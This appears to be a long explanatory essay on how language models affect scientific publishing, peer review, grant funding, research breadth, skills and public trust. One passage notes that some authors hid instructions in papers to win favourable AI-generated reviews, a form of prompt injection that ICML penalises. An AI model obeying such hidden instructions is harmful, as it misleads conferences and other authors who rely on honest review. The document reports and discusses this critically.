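
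### Counting fabricated references

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist. A made-up reference is useful evidence because anyone can check whether the work exists without having to guess who or what wrote the text.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints against large databases of publications. Some references had always failed to match, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before language models. They estimated that by August 2025 this excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of medical and biological journal articles, and 0.39% on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. On SSRN, which hosts social science and law preprints, it was 1.91%. For all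 of 2025, they estimated an excess of 146,932 unmatched references across the four collections they studied.

A second count, published by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, is far lower. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The difference is probably due partly to method. Topaz and colleagues counted only the individual references they identified as fabricated, so their figure leaves out any they could not identify. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would also include references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons.

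Both studies show that the problem is growing. In *The Lancet*'s count, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Fabricated references also appear in papers at computer science conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed fabricated references at SIGCSE TS, the conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

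That study also shows why a program should not make the final decision. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. ICLR's software also flagged genuine references in 2026, such as papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people, including the programme chairs, therefore checked each submission with flagged references before the conference rejected it, and the authors could still appeal. In total, ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking its rules, including these.

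### arXiv's one-year suspension

Authors can now lose access to arXiv for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model produced. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty in May 2026. The librarian Aaron Tay notes that he did so in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. 404 Media quotes Dietterich's examples of such evidence, which are invented references and comments that the model left in the text, such as a note asking the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year, the penalized authors could post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted.

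arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version in July to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. arXiv requires peer-reviewed work from them only in some cases, and typically lifts that condition after three such papers. TechSpot adds that moderators must verify the evidence first and that authors can appeal before a ban becomes final.

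Dietterich justifies the penalty by saying that once authors have left such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper." That goes too far for a single false reference, since a paper with one invented reference out of 60 may still contain a good experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from papers in which a few references were false and the great majority real. A false reference is still a reason for suspicion, because looking up a reference takes a minute, and authors who skipped that check may well have skipped harder ones.

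Enforcement is the weak point. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators missed 78.8% of non-existent references during the study period, which preceded the announcement. The researchers also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. The published articles still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references.

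The ban will also fall mostly on beginners. On arXiv, papers with such references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and about a third of these senior authors had published none. A year without arXiv harms a doctoral student looking for a first job far more than it harms a professor. arXiv could prevent many of these cases by checking references when authors upload a paper and showing them any references it could not find. False alarms would matter little because authors could dismiss them at once. Authors who posted an invented reference after a warning would have no excuse.

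### When relying on AI becomes misconduct

A finding of research misconduct is official and can end a career, unlike a suspension from arXiv, which is a private organization's decision. In the United States, a federal regulation revised in 2024 covers research funded by the Public Health Service, including NIH grants. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, released guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to the University of Arizona, the guidance explains how the existing definitions of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism apply and makes no new rules.

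Using AI is not misconduct in itself, and a high detector score does not prove misconduct under these rules. Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* explains that the guidance leaves the legal test unchanged. The conduct must depart significantly from accepted practice, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must show that both are more likely than not.

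Researchers cannot avoid responsibility for misconduct by blaming the software. NSF made this explicit in December 2025, when it extended its definition of misconduct to include acts committed through "artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools", according to Utah State University. The definition also covers people who review proposals.

Recklessness is the standard most likely to matter when a model makes the error. The federal regulation defines it as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The published analysis of the blood-pressure trial left out 20 patients, and leaving out data so that the record misrepresents the research is falsification. If the statistician had warned the physician that the agent discards incomplete records, submitting the paper anyway would have been at least reckless. If the physician had instead relied on a tool that the hospital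 had tested and approved for such trials, the mistake would probably have been an honest one.

It is difficult to judge a physician who received no warning but knew that nobody on the team could read the code. Everyone has heard that models make mistakes, so counting that general knowledge as a known risk would make almost any unchecked use of AI reckless. But disregarding it would give researchers a reason to avoid finding out what their tools do wrong. The better test is whether the researcher had a specific reason to doubt this use of this tool, or skipped a check that others in the field consider basic. A physician who commissioned an analysis that nobody could check would often fail that test.

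Institutions struggled to separate recklessness from negligence even before AI agents existed, especially when the accused was the senior author who supervised the work, as *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings* (2023) reports. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) now offers non-binding recommendations. Supervisors may still be liable when somebody else ran the model. In *ORI v. Kreipke* (2018), a judge held that an author or laboratory head could be liable merely for "recklessly" permitting false material in a paper. The ruling, quoted in a law firm's note to clients, *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, applied the regulation as it stood before the revision.

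An invented reference less clearly counts as fabrication under the regulation, which refers to making up data or results, because a reference is not obviously either. But NIH (2026) lists hallucinated references among the concerns about misconduct that AI tools raise, and says that it handles possible cases with the Office of Research Integrity.

Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains that failure to produce research records can count as evidence of misconduct if the institution shows that the researcher intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed, withheld or failed to keep them. Many AI services delete conversations after a set time, so a team that lets an agent run its analysis should save the logs itself.

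If a model invents data and the researchers honestly fail to notice, the paper is false, but nobody has committed misconduct under rules that require a guilty state of mind. In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady expects AI to increase this kind of unintentional fabrication and argues for standards that apply before the research takes place. Such standards would also help with the difficult case above, because a physician who ignored a written rule about checking code could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

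### One co-author's breach

When ICML rejected 497 papers, it also punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong. ICML had warned of this in its published rules. Its *Peer-review Ethics* states that if a reviewer who is also an author breaks the LLM policy, the conference may reject every paper on which that reviewer is an author, whatever its merit. It allows the same penalty when authors hide instructions in a paper to win a favourable AI review, and in that case it states explicitly that the penalty can apply even if the other authors did not know.

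There is a good case for the rejections. Under reciprocal reviewing, a team gets its paper reviewed in exchange for one member reviewing other people's papers, and a member who passes that job to a model has not met the team's obligation. Removing the reviewer from the pool would be a weak punishment for someone who did not want to review. The reviewers had also agreed to the ban, and ICML had not assigned it to anyone who preferred the permissive policy. The breaches harmed authors, some of whom had specifically required that no LLM be used on their papers.

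The case against this penalty is that the co-authors could not have prevented the breach. Reviews are confidential, so a doctoral student is not allowed to read the ones a supervisor is writing. If people are responsible only for what they control, as Matthias held, the student bears no responsibility. The penalty was also uneven. The other 108 reviewers whom ICML caught were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission, and lost no papers for the same conduct. Most of those who broke the ban were never caught. A rejection also hurts the student more than a professor with ten submissions, because the student may have only one paper and will have to wait months for a decision elsewhere.

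The objection is much weaker when the fault is in the paper itself. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper's contents, and any of them could have looked up the references before agreeing to be listed as an author. Even then, arXiv makes sensible exceptions. If one member of a collaboration of thousands of physicists posted a bad manuscript, arXiv would not suspend them all, but would leave the main penalty to the collaboration. Someone who adds an author's name without permission commits serious misconduct, and the person named is not at fault.

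For a breach in a review, it would be fairer to penalize only the reviewer. The conference could bar the reviewer from submitting for a year or two, and keep the reviewer's current paper under consideration if a qualified coauthor took over the reviews. Some teams have no other qualified author, and the organizers would have to manage late replacements. But ICML's area chairs already had to look for new reviewers after it deleted the 795 reviews. ICML also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules, which it may share with other conferences and journals on request, so they could also penalize the reviewer without penalizing the student.

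## What cheap papers and automated review may do to science and the public

A conference that bars a dishonest reviewer has to find a replacement, and it has more papers to review every year. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same period, according to Kim and colleagues. AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000, which Verma puts at about twice the previous year's number.

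For ICML's main track, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, or 3.8 reviews per paper and 5.2 per reviewer. If a careful review takes four hours, the reviews took about 363,000 hours of unpaid expert work, equal to a year of full-time work by 180 people. ICML had more than four authors for every reviewer, so it could in principle recruit more authors to review, but many are beginners who would struggle to spot a badly designed experiment.

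Preprint servers have grown as well. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled in each period, growing by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two.

AI probably explains much of that acceleration, but not all of the growth at conferences. The ICLR chairs point out that machine learning was expanding quickly before any model could do a substantial part of the research. In their view, the change is that people who don't know a field and cannot check a paper's main claims can now produce something that looks like a publication.

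### Limits on how much one person may submit

Conferences, preprint servers and funders have started to ration submissions:

| Rule | Limit | Who must keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | Every author |
| ICLR 2027 | One paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer | Every author |
| arXiv, from October 2026 | Two submissions a month, and three active at once | The person who submits |
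| arXiv computer science, from late 2025 | Review articles and position papers only after peer review | All authors |
| NIH, from September 2025 | Six applications a year | The scientist who leads the project |

ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author will hardly reduce its load, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number in 2026. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to so many papers. They set the limit high to protect junior researchers, who often cannot control how many papers their professor joins.

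The limit on newcomers matters more. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. About 40% of the submissions with no qualified reviewer had authors who had submitted several such papers. The new limit can therefore remove at most 8% of all submissions, and fewer in practice because each author may keep one.

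If authors are still over a limit at the deadline, ICLR rejects their excess papers at random. Cao, Li and colleagues show that once a paper-limit problem involves more than three authors, a conference cannot always enforce the limit without harming people who kept within it. Suppose the limit is 20 and a professor joins 21 papers, each with a different doctoral student. One student loses a paper, perhaps the only one they wrote all year. This is unfair in the same way as ICML's rejection of papers over a co-author's review, though here nobody has been dishonest.

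The limit on newcomers also gives them a reason to list a qualified researcher who did none of the work as an author, which is known as gift authorship. ICLR acknowledges this danger and asks people to report offers of it. The rule is meant to protect reviewers' time, but it could lead to more papers listing authors who cannot defend them.

ICML chose a different method in 2026. To discourage "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, it told authors that each of their submissions counts as prior work for the others. A second paper on the same theme therefore has to be new compared with the first. A productive team can still submit ten different papers, but the rule relies on reviewers, who are short of time, to notice overlap.

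arXiv's restriction on review articles in computer science came after it received many that were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media quotes it. Its monthly limit applies to every subject. telescoper (2026), a blogger on astronomy, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit, since only the submitter's total counts. A group of six could still post 12 papers a month.

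Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv basing the limit on how many volunteer moderators it has, when scientists with AI tools and automated laboratories can now finish in days what used to take months. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. The objection is reasonable when others need a result quickly, such as a correction. But two papers a month is 24 a year, and few people could properly check and defend more than that. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. The limit would be easier to justify if arXiv made exceptions for teams that can show how they checked their work.

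### Grant applications

The same problem has higher stakes for funders because they give out money. NIH (2025) set its limit on applications in a July 2025 notice, NOT-OD-25-132, after finding that AI had let individual scientists submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The notice exempts training and conference grants. NIH also refuses to treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" any section of it. If NIH discovers such use of AI after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity.

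The notice allows limited help from AI but doesn't define "substantially developed". NIH is concerned with where the idea came from, but it says it will look for AI-generated text, and detectors assess only the wording. They may flag a scientist who had the idea and let a model draft the background section, and will probably miss one who took a hypothesis from a chatbot and wrote the application by hand. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate.

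Applications have kept increasing despite the limit. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round of decisions, then more than 35,000 for January 2027 before the small-business deadlines had passed. To cope, NIH's review panels will discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings instead of about half. The panels place the middle third in a category called "competitive but not discussed", which NIH can still fund.

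AI is only one possible cause. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026) reports that success rates fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 financial year. A major reason was that NIH began paying for several years of a grant at once, which leaves less money for new grants. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) examines the effect of this change. NIH also made fewer awards in 2025 and fewer again in 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (AAMC, 2026). Scientists whose well-reviewed proposals were not funded naturally applied again.

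A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If each application has a chance $p$ of success, a scientist needs $1/p$ applications on average to win a grant. That is 5 at a success rate of 20% and 7.7 at 13%. If everyone kept applying until they succeeded, applications would rise by more than half without any help from AI. But some people give up, and others use AI to write the extra applications they now need. Falling success rates and AI use reinforce each other, and we cannot separate their effects from the totals alone. The limit stopped people from sending in 40 applications at a time, but applications still reached a record, so the growth probably comes from many scientists each applying somewhat more often.

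At a 13% success rate, a researcher who submits six applications in a year still has a 43% chance of winning nothing, if the results are independent. A funder that wants fewer applications would do more by raising the success rate than by lowering the limit on applications, but that requires money or much shorter first-round proposals.

Funders can also let AI reject grant applications. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI eliminated half the applications in a call for cybersecurity research before any person had read them. UKRI, the British government's main research funder, funded the call.

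The best available evidence on how well models judge research ideas does not support using them to screen funding proposals. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own recent preprints. Three AI systems rated the same ideas, and the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. At a correlation of 0.35, if both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a funder that rejects the half of proposals with the lowest AI ratings also rejects about a quarter of those that experts would place in the top tenth. Newer models may do better, and full proposals contain more to judge than a single idea, but applicants whose proposals no person has read would still have nobody to ask why they were rejected.

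### More output, and prose that says less about its author

The best measurement of how language models affect scientific output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers took 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024 and estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a model had helped to write it. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the date of the first abstract that showed signs of such help, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after that date.

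Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gain was greatest for people likely to find English hard. It ranged from 43% to 89%, depending on the server, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern fits what second-language writers say about how much extra time working in English takes them.

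Kusumegi and colleagues stress that these figures are associations. A scientist who posts many papers has more chances to be flagged, and can only become an adopter in a month with a new paper, so a busy period may look like the result of adoption. The researchers repeated the analysis with other detection methods and thresholds, and the increase remained, though its size varied. The data end before reasoning models and agents, which are likely to have a larger effect on output.

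Their result on writing is more troubling. They measured how complex each abstract was with the Flesch reading-ease score:

$$\text{ease} = 206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where lower scores mean more complex writing, a text with 20-word sentences and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, while one with 30-word sentences and two syllables per word scores about 7. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

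This does not mean that using a model makes the science worse, since complex wording within the AI-assisted group may reflect how much of the writing the author left to the model. Either way, polished prose is no longer a reliable sign of careful work, as Kretschmer found at SODA.

Editors can no longer use the quality of the writing as a shortcut for judging a paper, though this was always unfair to good chemists with poor English. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely on the author's reputation and university, which would take away much of what second-language writers have gained. Checking part of the substance would be fairer, even if it is only one analysis or proof chosen at random.

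### Time saved, and where the work goes

Scientists say AI saves them seven hours a week, nearly a full working day. Codreanu and colleagues found that most of this time goes back into research, and that scientists also report more insights from other fields. The study was led by a company that sells AI, and it relies on scientists' own estimates, though people are poor at judging how long a task would have taken without AI. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) adds that scientists spend some of the saved time checking the model's work.

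Codreanu and colleagues' most useful finding is about what happens next. Some 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. AI speeds up reading, coding and analysis, but does much less for experiments, as Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, explains. If AI makes a share $p$ of a project $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

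$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a cell biologist spends 40% of a project at the computer and 60% in the laboratory. If the computer work becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.56 times as fast. Even if the computer work took no time at all, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast, because the cells still take as long to grow. If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and now gets 15, it is left with 60 untested ideas a year, and somebody has to choose which ideas to drop.

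Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for funders and policymakers. In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu similarly says that discovery as a whole still depends on tasks that AI does less well. Funding laboratory technicians, shared equipment and replication studies may therefore now advance science more than funding further ideas.

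Mathematics largely escapes this limit because a proof assistant can check a long argument in minutes. The faster algorithm for 3SUM is clearly a new result, and confirming it required no lab work. Progress in biology is real but takes longer to establish. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems that *Nature* reported on in 2026. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and proposes experiments, and FutureHouse's Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Both did in hours what would take a team weeks or months. A candidate treatment still has to go through trials in patients, which take years and often fail.

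Forecasts that AI will speed up discovery are much stronger than the measured evidence. In OpenAI's survey of 250 people, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had been asked to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Other scientists are less hopeful. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of American respondents expected it to improve the quality of their work.

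A prominent piece of evidence for AI's benefits to science has also proved unreliable. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a preprint reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials once they had AI. Economists and journalists praised it widely, and people who wanted the result to be true were quick to believe it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

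### Do scientists study fewer subjects?

AI may help individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues tested this on 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and led their own projects 1.4 years earlier.

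To measure breadth, the researchers used a program to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar numbers. They then treated the papers as points in space and measured how spread out each batch was. Batches of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers, and AI papers clustered in areas where data were plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

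Most of this evidence is about an older kind of AI. The data run from 1980 to 2025, and only the last three years fall in the era of generative models. Hao and colleagues call their analysis of those years preliminary. Common methods in the sample include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and image-recognition networks. A method that needs thousands of labelled examples attracts researchers to subjects that have them. A chatbot that suggests hypotheses could narrow research for different reasons, or not at all. AI papers also made up only 0.75% of the total, so a 4.63% difference between them and the rest cannot have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much.

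Bao and colleagues had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses for recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the hypotheses. Models that answer at once proposed very similar ideas. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed a wider range. But every system proposed fewer null hypotheses than people did. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or difference, for example that a drug does not lower blood pressure. Scientists rarely publish such claims, so models have few to learn from.

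Published papers seem to show the same trend. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science for null claims, such as a report of no difference. The share of papers with none in the abstract had been falling for years, probably thanks to reforms such as registering studies in advance. After ChatGPT appeared, that share rose again, and it rose more in medicine, where scientists use AI more, than in social science. The timing fits an effect of AI but doesn't prove one. The rise also doesn't show that scientists have stopped testing for null results, because a model asked to shorten an abstract may cut the sentence that reports one.

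Some evidence points the other way. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited more books, as well as newer and less famous papers. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI could greatly widen the search, since a system can compare whole families of theories of gravity that no individual would have time to work through. The wider range of the reasoning models gives this prediction some support.

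Scientists may narrow the range of research more than models do. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' study also reported a shift towards safer questions. Even if a model proposed many unusual hypotheses, its user might still test the familiar one. Funders could counteract this by reserving money for null results and for subjects with little data, whichever tools researchers use.

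### When many studies share an error

Scientists normally trust a result more when several teams find it. This works because different teams make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Bao and colleagues express what happens when the teams share a tool in a simple equation. If $\theta_j$ is the true answer to question $j$, study $i$ reports

$$\hat{\theta}_{i,j} = \theta_j + B_j + \varepsilon_{i,j}$$

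Here $\varepsilon_{i,j}$ is the study's own error, and $B_j$ is an error that all the studies share. Averaging over many studies shrinks the effect of $\varepsilon_{i,j}$ but not of $B_j$.

Suppose ten hospitals run the blood-pressure trial with the agent that reported an effect of 6 points instead of 4, and each result also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their average will be 6, give or take 0.6. With a hundred hospitals, it will still be 6, give or take 0.2. The extra trials make doctors more certain of the wrong number. AI reviewers built on the same model might well miss the fault in all of them.

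Even without a constant bias, shared errors reduce what extra papers are worth. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ studies tell us as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.1$, a hundred studies are worth about nine, and a thousand are worth about ten. AI makes it cheap to go from a hundred to a thousand, and at that correlation the gain is almost nothing.

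Bao and colleagues simulated how AI might affect scientific knowledge. In the simulation, AI added most in new fields with few studies and could do net harm in mature ones, where shared errors outweighed the extra output. Net knowledge was lower when AI suppressed null results (0.47 on the simulation's scale) than when it did not (0.76). These results depend on assumptions the researchers chose, so they show that such harm is possible, not that it is happening. Even so, a team that repeats someone else's study should use a different model, or analyse at least part of the data without one, because either precaution takes little effort.

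### Understanding and skill

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". Like Mirończuk, they warn about a false sense of understanding, and they describe two other illusions. Scientists may believe that the tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it. They may also believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those AI can test.

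The nurses' study could have missed a hypothesis in this way. A model can sort 1,200 written answers overnight, so the team asks which reason is most common. No researcher spends a week on a ward, where he or she might discover that nurses leave night shifts for a reason they would not write on a form.

Messeri and Crockett draw on psychological research into how people rely on others' knowledge, but they did not measure whether scientists who use AI understand less, and good evidence on that is still scarce. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up about a third of their requests to ChatGPT by asking it to clarify, check or revise its answer, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This suggests that scientists take some care where it matters, but the logs don't record what they checked elsewhere or whether they understood the final answer. In the survey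 that Issues in Science and Technology cites, only 27% of researchers thought they had enough training in AI tools, which means many at least know they may be missing something.

There is better evidence on how AI affects skill, though it comes from schools and medicine, not scientific research. Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils learning mathematics. Pupils given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Experienced people may lose skill too. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues found that Polish doctors detected precancerous growths in 28% of unassisted bowel examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22% afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned,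 so something else at the clinics may have contributed.

Young scientists learn statistics largely by making mistakes with real data and having someone point them out. If a model does the routine analyses, they miss that practice. There may also be fewer jobs for them, since Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31% fewer junior scientists, an average of two instead of nearly three. But junior scientists who used AI themselves were more likely to go on to lead research, and Kim and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped people learn.

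The hospital statistician who could have caught the missing patients learned the trade without a language model. Hospitals will still need people with that skill in fifteen years, and rules that require human checks will achieve little if no one can do them. Doctoral programmes could have students do a few full analyses and reviews by hand before they use a model, much as medical schools teach students to examine a patient before ordering a scan.

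### Errors that feed later models, and dependence on a few companies

Language models learn from scientific papers, so they can repeat mistakes in the literature. In 2025 Snoswell and colleagues traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from two neighbouring columns. The phrase later appeared in new papers, possibly through a translation error, and language models learned to produce it. Fabricated references can spread the same way once a few authors have copied them.

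Some researchers fear a general decline as models train on more text from other models. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on its predecessors' output gradually forgets rare cases. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this mostly does not happen if developers keep the original human data and add to it. Science has decades of papers from before 2022, so a general collapse looks unlikely, but a slow loss of particular kinds of knowledge is easier to imagine. If models propose few null hypotheses, and papers then contain fewer null results, the next models will have fewer to learn from.

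Science is also coming to depend on a small number of AI companies. These companies set the prices and decide when to withdraw models that laboratories have built their methods on. They have provided conferences with systems that check and review papers. They also hold much of the evidence on how AI affects research, since Google and OpenAI can study millions of conversations that outsiders cannot see.

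Universities can reduce this dependence by downloading models and running them themselves, or by keeping the ability to switch suppliers, but neither guarantees a variety of ideas. Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company generated more similar hypotheses than models from different companies, probably because all of them are trained on much the same text by much the same methods. A laboratory that uses three companies' models is well protected against a price rise, but may still get similar ideas from all three.

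### What the public can rely on

Few people outside a field can judge its papers, so they rely on experts to judge them. One reason ICLR gives for peer review is that people base political, business and personal decisions on research they cannot evaluate themselves.

There is little sign so far that AI has damaged trust in science as a whole. In October 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center found that 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, slightly more than the year before. In another Pew survey, from June 2025, two-thirds of respondents also thought AI should play some part in developing new medicines, although half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Experiments show that people trust an individual less for handing work to a model, but they test reactions to a single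 person or text. They cannot show how a large number of weak papers would affect the reputation of science over several years.

If people went on trusting published research after the checks behind it had weakened, the problem would be harder to notice than a fall in trust, which surveys would easily show. A patient with high blood pressure can't know whether a trial's reviewers had time to compare the number of patients analysed with the number enrolled, and the patient's doctor usually doesn't know either. Journals could print a note beside each paper listing what its reviewers had checked. These notes would be embarrassing at first, since many would show that reviewers had only read the text, but they would also show funders which checks they need to pay for.
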